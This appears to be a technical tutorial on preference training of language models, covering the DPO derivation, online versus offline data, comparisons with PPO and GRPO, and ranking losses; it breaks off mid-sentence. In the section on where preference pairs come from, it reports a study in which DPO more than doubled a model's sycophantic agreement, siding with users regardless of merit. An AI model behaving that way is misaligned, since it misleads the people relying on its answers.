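# Online preference training of language models with ranking losses

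## From a pretrained model to preference pairs and the DPO loss

Online preference training adjusts a language model after its first, very large training run. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, an annotator (a person, another model or an automatic checker) ranks them, and a training step makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. In the cheaper offline form, developers collect the ranked responses once and train on that fixed set. Both forms use a ranking loss, a quantity that falls when the model scores better responses above worse ones. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

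### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

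$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means the rule that picks actions. These products shrink fast as responses get longer. If each token in a 200-token response has probability one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Practitioners therefore work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (about −139 in this case).

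Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token across an enormous body of text. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, says this text usually amounts to 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the example prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gave the name and the dates of both terms, then stopped. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, attributed such behaviour to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task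 from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first repair. Somebody writes good responses to a set of prompts, and training continues with the same next-token loss on those responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y^{\star}_t \mid x, y^{\star}_{<t})$$

where $y^{\star}$ is the demonstration. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and trained on about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Recipes have grown since. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reran most of the post-training recipe of the open model Olmo 3, used 2.1 million demonstrations followed by 150,000 preference pairs. Even so, this is small next to pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for Olmo 3 7B against 45 billion for everything in post-training,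 which is under one per cent.

### Why compare responses instead of writing better ones

SFT needs somebody who can write the ideal answer. It also raises the probability of every demonstration, good or mediocre, and its data contains no examples of what to avoid. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes both problems in practice. The fine-tuned model learned from the annotators' poorly written answers as well as their good ones, and the skill of the best annotators limited its performance. The same annotators could still compare two answers that were better than anything they would have written. Lambert gives the example of poetry, where most people can tell which of two poems is better but very few can write a masterpiece.

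Comparisons are also quick. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), where people judged conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness, one categorical judgment took just under a minute of active work. (Asking the same people to explain their reasoning aloud brought the total to about six minutes.)

Annotators can rank responses or give each one a score, say out of ten. Scores seem to carry more information, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of human preferences to language models, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. In its synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that expert raters of paintings agreed with one another more on pairwise judgments than on scores in 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and criterion.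 We can only guess whether that margin carries over to paragraphs of text, though the direction matches what Ziegler and colleagues reported.

Comparisons are still noisy. When members of Ziegler's team chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. Any method that learns from such labels has to treat them as uncertain evidence about quality.

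### From comparisons to a reward

The standard treatment of the noise is the Bradley–Terry model, which is much older than language models and also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for its quality, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

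When two responses have equal rewards, the preference model predicts that annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, each one token long, with rewards 1, 0 and −1. Annotators who follow the preference model prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, and A to C 88% of the time.

The model's predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change them. The data therefore can't determine the absolute level of the rewards, and the derivation of DPO depends on this invariance. The model also assumes that one scale of quality fits everybody's judgments, so it rules out a group of annotators systematically preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

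In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the preference pairs. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Then they train the policy to earn high reward without straying far from a frozen copy of the model they started with, called the reference model and usually identical to the SFT model:

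$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of the log-ratio $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

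Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using the penalty despite this drawback. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, so a policy that produces very different text can get high scores for bad writing. The penalty also preserves some variety in the output. In their style tasks, where labellers judged only the style, staying close to the reference model kept the text coherent and on topic.

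Ouyang and colleagues optimised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. Their labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But PPO is laborious because the policy has to generate responses throughout training, the reward model has to score them, and there are many settings to get wrong. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether they could reach the same optimum without PPO.

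### The derivation of DPO

**The best policy.** Write $h_\pi(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response under the policy $\pi$, leaving the prompt out of the symbol. Since the KL term is the average of $h_\pi(y)$ over the policy's own responses, it fits inside the same expectation as the reward, and the objective becomes the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\, h_\pi(y)$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $h_\pi(y) - r(x,y)/\beta$. Let $g(y)$ stand for $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the reference probability scaled up or down by the reward. The quantity to minimise is then

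$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(y)}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. Its values don't sum to one, but dividing them by their total fixes that. Call the total the normaliser, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The expression is then a genuine KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

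$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with reward, and rescale. For the three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and beta equal to 1, the arithmetic goes like this:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 |
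| Reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| $e^{r/\beta}$ | 2.718 | 1.000 | 0.368 | |
| Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | 0.544 | 0.500 | 0.110 | $Z$ = 1.154 |
| Optimal policy | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Log-ratio to reference | 0.857 | −0.143 | −1.143 | |

The reference model has an average reward of −0.1 and a KL of zero. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 but a KL of 1.61, so its reward minus KL is −0.61, which is worse than not training at all. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.38 and a KL of 0.23, for a difference of 0.14.

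In the table, B beats C in most comparisons, yet its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.43 in the ideal solution because A's probability rises. Under this objective, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 0.143 here. A drop in the probability of a chosen response is therefore not by itself a sign that training has gone wrong.

**The reward, rewritten.** For three responses $Z$ is trivial. For real ones it is hopeless: with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are around $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

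$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The table confirms it: adding 0.143 to each log-ratio returns the rewards 1, 0 and −1.

**The normaliser cancels.** Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both. It drops out:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_{\pi^*}(y_1) - h_{\pi^*}(y_2)]\big)$$

For a given beta, the preference probabilities now depend only on two language models, the optimal policy and the reference.

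**The loss.** What remains is ordinary statistical fitting. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, write $h_\theta$ for its log-ratio, and choose its weights so that the $N$ labelled pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ become as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

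A response's implicit reward is beta times its log-ratio, a score that the policy assigns without a separate reward model. The margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta \times \text{margin})$, and each update widens the margin, most strongly on pairs where the rejected response still has the higher implicit reward. The computation takes four log-probabilities per pair. Two come from the frozen reference, so a developer can calculate them once and store them. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory use.

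At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. At the optimal policy in the example, the margin between A and B is exactly 1. A label favouring A then gives a loss of 0.313, and a label favouring B gives 1.313. With 73% of labels favouring A and 27% favouring B, the average loss is 0.582, the lowest any policy can reach on that pair. Disagreement among annotators stops the margin from growing further. If the file holds only one label for the pair, favouring A, the loss keeps falling as B's probability goes to zero, for any positive beta.

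In their own tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO, and open-model developers adopted it widely from late 2023. Developers still use it, but not always at the same point in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts preference tuning between SFT and reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, one of the open models examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), has its DPO stage after reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert, who has built several models with DPO, says he thinks it leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering staff to use methods that can produce better models.

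### Reading beta across papers

Under the convention above, the policy stays closer to the reference as beta increases. For the three responses, a beta of 5 gives rounded probabilities of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.25, barely different from the starting ones, while a beta of 0.1 puts 99.99% of the probability on A.

Published values of beta are hard to compare because some runs use length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before multiplying by beta. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports a beta of 0.1 for its final DPO stage, while *WildTrace* (2026) reports 5 for a DPO run on Olmo 3 7B. The Olmo 3 value is presumably for the length-normalised loss, since *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) also uses 5 with that loss for a smaller model from the same developer. Dividing a length-normalised beta by the response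 length gives the equivalent beta for the full sum, so 5 is equivalent to 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token one. On long answers, a length-normalised beta of 5 is therefore less conservative than a standard beta of 0.1, even though the number is fifty times larger.

If a paper puts its coefficient on the reward instead of the KL term, that coefficient is 1/beta. In IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, beta has the same meaning as in DPO, and the loss pushes the margin towards 1/(2·beta). SimPO has no reference model, so its beta only scales the log-probabilities and cannot be converted into a regularisation strength.

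### Where the pairs come from

The DPO loss is an average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and the derivation doesn't restrict where those responses come from. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and labels are plentiful for enough pairs to link every response to every other, then every dataset leads to the same optimum. Real training satisfies none of these conditions, so the choice of pairs affects the result.

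If annotators in the A/B/C example only ever compare A with B, the loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities and leaves C's probability free. The optimal policy, which puts 0.10 on C, minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that puts 0.05 on A, 0.05 on B and 0.90 on C, the worst of the three responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which 0.9 of the probability lands on a response that appears in no comparison. That example gives the response a reference probability of exactly zero, which a real model never does, but the same problem arises in the A/B/C example without that assumption.

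The severity of this problem in practice depends on the path training takes. If each response had its own adjustable weight, gradient descent from the reference would end at roughly 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. C would stay far below 0.90 but still rise slightly, when it should have dropped to 0.10. Real networks share weights between responses, so the drift is harder to predict. In a small synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23. A separate reward model trained on the same labels also has no information about such responses, but they argue for PPO because the policy generates these responses during training, and the KL penalty then acts on them directly.

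Besides missing comparisons, DPO has a problem when the policy cannot represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the result then depends on how often each pair appears, even with unlimited and perfectly Bradley–Terry labels. In its example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, the starting policy is uniform, and the model has a single parameter that can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most comparisons set the first response against the third, training raises the first and lowers the second, which is the best, so average reward falls below its starting value. A language model has billions of parameters, but it also has vastly more possible responses, so the mismatch remains. The example does not show how large the effect is at that scale.

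Rafailov and colleagues described the intended procedure as sampling both responses from the reference model and having people label them. In practice, they wrote, people would prefer to reuse public preference datasets. Their dialogue experiment used a public dataset of 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown model. To reduce the mismatch between that model and the reference model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference.

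The derivation leaves open whether the responses should come from the current model, a stronger one, or a dataset collected years ago, and current recipes still differ. The LLMON work used about a thousand pairs sampled from the model in training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how, for a large share of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers took the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, so neither came from the model they were training. In that study, the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, siding with the user regardless of merit, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate more than training on a second set that a GPT model had judged. The two sets differ in more than who wrote the responses, so this comparison does not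 isolate the source as the cause, but it does show that the same model trained with the same loss can behave differently depending on the dataset.

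## What makes preference training online

Papers on preference training use "online" for two properties of the data: who wrote the responses and when they were judged. Data is on-policy if the current version of the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy if they came from a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. Feedback is online if an annotator judges responses during training, and offline if the developers collected every label beforehand. The two properties are easy to confuse because a fixed public dataset is both off-policy and offline, while a live training loop is both on-policy and online.

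The literature has no agreed definition of online preference training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formally define online learning as training on responses generated by the current policy, but a few paragraphs later they allow that online training can be off-policy. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, call training offline when the developer can no longer query the annotator. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) bases the distinction on how the reward model gets its data, which makes classic RLHF with a reward model fitted once an offline method, although Guo and colleagues call the same procedure online.

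### Three hard cases

A developer can take pairs from an old dataset and have a language model rank each one just before the policy trains on it. The feedback is then online, but the data is still off-policy. If the annotator and its instructions never change, this has no advantage over ranking the whole dataset in advance, because neither the pairs nor the ranking standard depends on the policy. Ranking during training helps only if the developer uses the policy's current state to choose which pairs to label, or revises the standard as training proceeds.

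Some preference training uses the model's own responses, judged once before training. For example, *Q-Probe* (2024), a method for steering a language model towards high reward, has an offline setting that uses labelled samples from the base model. Such data is on-policy only for the first update, so Guo and colleagues class it as off-policy. Practitioners use the term "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies it to the preference data for Tülu 3 because the responses, which came from many models, included some from the model about to be trained.

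When a reward model trained on old data scores new responses, both properties of online training hold, because the policy writes the responses and gets scores for them straight away. But the scores rest on old human preferences, and the reward model may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that some researchers class this setup as offline for that reason, but counts it as online for simplicity. A frozen reward model adds no new information about what people want, though it can still give low scores to bad responses that the policy has only just started to produce. Dong and colleagues rely on this, conjecturing that reward models generalise better than policies do. However, when Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a frozen reward model, the resulting model won fewer than 30% of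 comparisons against one trained by online DPO with a large language model as annotator.

One remedy is to keep collecting some fresh judgments. In each round of *AERO* (2026), the latest policy generates 20 responses per prompt. A group of reward models labels the pairs on which they agree, and a trusted annotator labels the rest. Only the annotator's labels go back into training the reward models, which would otherwise learn from their own predictions.

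From here on, "online training" without qualification means that both properties hold at every update.

### The loop of online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues built the simplest complete version, using a language model as the annotator. Their policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 128 prompts. Guo and colleagues took theirs from existing preference datasets and ignored the responses that came with them.
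2. Have the current policy write two responses to each prompt.
3. Show the annotator, the larger PaLM 2-L, both responses and ask which is better. The program reads off the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", repeats the question with the responses swapped, and averages, because the order affects the verdict.
4. Apply a ranking loss such as DPO to the labelled pairs, take one gradient step, and return to the first step with the updated weights.

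Human raters preferred the resulting models to their offline counterparts. A model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 judged pairs. People would need roughly 4,000 hours to judge that many pairs at the speed of those in *PERSONAJUDGE*, who took just under a minute per judgment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) argues that RLHF is naturally an online problem that has become an offline one because of cost.

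### Why no gradient passes through sampling and judging

The policy's weights $\theta$ affect this loop in two places. They determine which responses the policy writes, and therefore which pairs the annotator sees, and they determine the log-probabilities in the loss. A full derivative of the expected loss $\ell$ has a term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(y_w, y_l; \theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

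Guo and colleagues keep the first term and drop the second, so each update treats the labelled pair as if it came from a fixed dataset.

The stated reason for omitting the second term is practical, and it is a strong one. Drawing a token and picking a winner are both discrete steps, so ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through them. Estimating the second term would require the noisy policy-gradient methods that DPO was meant to avoid.

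A better reason is that the second term pushes the policy in the wrong direction. It lowers the expected loss by changing which pairs the policy produces, and the loss is lowest on pairs that are easy to rank. In the earlier example, with beta equal to 1, the optimal policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. With Bradley–Terry labels, the first term is zero at this optimum, so on average training with it alone leaves the policy unchanged, as it should. The average loss is 0.37 on an A–C pair, 0.58 on an A–B or B–C pair, and 0.69 when the policy writes the same response twice. More A–C pairs would lower the average, so the second term raises the probability of C, the worst response, at the expense of B.

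Without the second term, the training loss is a poor measure of progress. Each update lowers the loss on the current pairs, but the next batch comes from a slightly different policy, so the losses on the two batches aren't directly comparable.

### Two distribution shifts

Training on a fixed dataset creates a mismatch between the responses in the data and the responses the policy would generate. Guo and colleagues divide this mismatch into two parts. The initial shift is the gap between the source of the dataset's responses and the policy at the start of training. The gradual shift, which begins at zero and grows, is the gap between the starting policy and the current one.

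Only resampling during training addresses both the initial shift and the gradual one. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues did, reduces only the initial shift. Sampling every pair from the starting model removes the initial shift, but the gradual one still grows.

As evidence of an initial shift, Guo and colleagues showed that GPT-2 Large gives clearly lower probability to responses from PaLM 2-S than to its own, as expected for two such different models. For the gradual shift, Dong and colleagues cite an RLHF run by Anthropic in which the policy's responses became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times as likely as they were at the start. Making each token in a 250-token response about 10% more likely is enough to produce this factor of about 70 billion, so small changes per token can make an old sample unrepresentative.

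Fresh sampling does nothing about changes in what users ask or in what people value, and Guo and colleagues list both as open problems.

### A scale from offline to online

Preference training can resample responses at every update, less often, or never. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate responses with a separate copy of the policy, called the generator, and define $s$ as the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, semi-online at larger finite values, and offline at $s = \infty$, where all responses are generated before training starts. Their semi-online runs, with $s$ from 5 to 100, performed close to the fully online ones.

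The scale $s$ measures only the gradual shift. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs had no initial shift because they used responses from the starting model. A public dataset written by other models also has an $s$ of infinity, but its responses are further from the policy than the ones in those runs.

Iterative DPO is towards the offline end. Dong and colleagues' recipe has three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current model writes several responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. DPO then trains the previous round's model for two passes over the pairs. With 128 pairs per batch, $s$ is roughly 300.

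A value of $s$ is hard to interpret without the batch size and learning rate, because all three determine how far the policy moves between refreshes. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, 100 updates covered up to 6,400 prompts from a very large pool. In their instruction-following runs, 100 updates would have meant three passes over the same thousand prompts, and they found that setting too unstable to use.

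Theoretical work often keeps old pairs too. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), each round adds a newly labelled pair to the earlier ones and computes the next policy from all of them. The feedback is online, but most of the data soon comes from earlier policies.

### Freezing or refreshing the reference model

The generator and the reference model can both be copies of the policy, but they have different functions, and a developer can refresh one without the other. Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference through all three rounds. Lanchantin and colleagues froze the reference for instruction following. For maths, they refreshed it along with the generator, and found that a frozen reference made collapse more likely.

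The choice changes what training aims at. With a frozen reference the target stays at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, suitably rescaled, however many rounds there are. If instead each round reaches its optimum and the result becomes the next reference, the exponents add up:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After $k$ rounds, the policy is the same as if it had been trained for a single round with a beta of $\beta/k$. In the three-response example, A has a probability of 0.47 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.89 after three. So if the reference is refreshed between rounds, the policy can end up far from the original model even when the reported beta is large.

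At the extreme, the developer refreshes the reference at every update. The policy then equals its reference whenever the program computes the loss, every margin is zero, and the gradient for a pair is

$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Beta now only scales the step size, and nothing limits how far the policy drifts. Lanchantin and colleagues' description suggests that their fully online maths runs worked this way.

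### Costs compared with PPO and GRPO

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs no pairs. It works from single scored responses, making each token more or less likely according to its advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. A second trained network, the critic, supplies the expectation. Write $\rho_t$ for the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises

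$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With clipping, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction, so a developer can take a few updates on the same samples before drawing new ones.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. If three of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, before any rescaling. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. Online DPO has the same limitation, since it cannot form a preference pair from eight correct answers.

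| | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the developer trains | Policy | Policy and critic | Policy |
| Other models needed | Reference, annotator | Reference, reward model | Reference, reward model or checker |
| Responses per prompt in the loss | 2 | 1 or more | The whole group, often 8 or so |
| Tolerance for stale samples | Loss accepts any source | A few updates, through clipping | A few updates, less well understood |

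Online DPO needs much less memory than PPO because it has no critic, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It saves little memory compared with GRPO, which also has no critic. Offline DPO can reuse stored reference log-probabilities, but online DPO must compute them for each new response.

DPO's advantage in samples is smaller than the table suggests. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO needs only two responses in the training step, which saves GPU memory. But getting those two can require generating many more. Dong and colleagues and *AERO* both sample many responses to get each pair, and a hard maths problem may take many attempts to produce one correct answer.

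Ranking losses looked most attractive when generation and training ran in parallel. With $s$ above 1, the generator can answer all the prompts for an interval at once, without waiting for the trainer. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) went further and generated new samples while training on the previous ones, so the feedback was online and the data slightly off-policy. Of the algorithms they tested, online DPO was the most robust to stale data. Their asynchronous run on Llama 3.1 8B was 40% faster than a synchronous one and reached the same final performance.

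Asynchronous training is harder with GRPO. An update has to wait for the slowest response in each group, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that with very stale samples, the ratios $\rho$ become so uneven that a handful of responses dominate each update. But reinforcement learning has been catching up, so tolerance for stale data is no longer a strong reason to choose DPO. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) got its best results when the generator could lag by up to eight updates, and an off-policy method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on maths and code.

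### Place in post-training recipes, 2022 to 2026

Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the published recipes in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. InstructGPT in 2022 used one pass of SFT, reward modelling and PPO. Llama 2 in 2023 repeated the reinforcement learning over several rounds. Llama 3 in 2024 replaced PPO with large-scale iterative DPO, running six rounds, each seeded by the best models from the previous round. Tülu 3, later that year, used a single DPO stage followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker decides whether an answer is correct. No recipe in the survey includes fully online DPO.

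DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning with checkable rewards the main stage of post-training, using GRPO. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says that DPO then "starts to disappear" from the leading recipes. Preferences remained mostly in the form of a reward model used during reinforcement learning. Lambert guesses that DPO is good at fixing problems left by SFT on other developers' outputs, and that laboratories with a well-developed pipeline have fewer such problems. He still expects it to help teams getting a first recipe working. Timbers suspects that fashion explains part of the change, and mentions that Nvidia saw large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super. Nobody in the conversation cites a controlled comparison, and laboratories that publish nothing may be doing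 something else.

The newest widespread change is on-policy distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, set the pattern: train several specialist models with reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one student. The student writes a response, and the relevant specialist, acting as teacher, supplies its own probability for every token. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a one-line change to GRPO, with a new advantage for each token:

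$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token has an advantage of 0.69 if the teacher assigns it twice the probability that the student does, and −1.39 if the teacher assigns it a quarter of the student's probability. As in online DPO, the current model generates the responses, feedback arrives during training, and no gradient flows through the feedback. But the teacher provides a number for every token, whereas a preference label provides one bit for two whole responses.

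DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers for on-policy distillation, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), and *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work released in November, used four. Not all models are trained with this method. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of multi-teacher on-policy distillation in the recipe for Kimi K2.5, and MAI-Thinking-1 merges its specialists by supervised fine-tuning on their outputs instead. Imitation alone does little to push a student past its teachers, so the later MiMo-V2.5 adds a reward for the final outcome to the teacher's signal.

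## Ranking losses for pairs of responses

The common ranking losses all score a response by some function of its log-probability. They differ in which function they use and in how they treat a pair once it is in the right order.

DPO, IPO and the usual modern form of SLiC all use the log-ratio as the score, so they depend only on the margin $m = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$. If $f(m)$ is the loss for one pair, the chain rule gives its gradient:

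$$\nabla_\theta f(m) = f'(m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model's weights are fixed, so its log-probabilities vanish from the bracket. Training moves against the gradient, which means that each step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with a strength of $-f'(m)$. Call this number the push. (Responses share weights, so the chosen response's probability can still fall in practice.)

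### The DPO gradient

For DPO, $f(m) = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, both in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, the probability of the wrong ranking under the policy's implicit rewards. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at 0 and 0.12 at 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin has to reach 20 before the factor drops to 0.12. The factor never reaches zero, so the margin on a pair with a single, unchanging label keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

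"Wrong" here means wrong relative to the reference model. In the running example, the reference gives A a probability of 0.2 and C a probability of 0.3, so A remains less likely than C until the margin passes 0.405, the logarithm of 1.5. By then the DPO factor has fallen to 0.4. The same thing happens with real models. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found that after DPO the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. The objective at least partly prescribes this result, which the paper treats as a defect, because a policy that stays near its reference will also keep many of the reference's preferences among responses.

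### Hinge losses: RRHF and SLiC

A hinge loss is zero whenever the chosen response leads by enough, and rises in a straight line as the lead shrinks or reverses. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, short for "rank responses to align human feedback", applied one to the average log-probability per token:

$$q_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Averaging stops longer responses from scoring worse merely because they are longer. For a single pair the loss is

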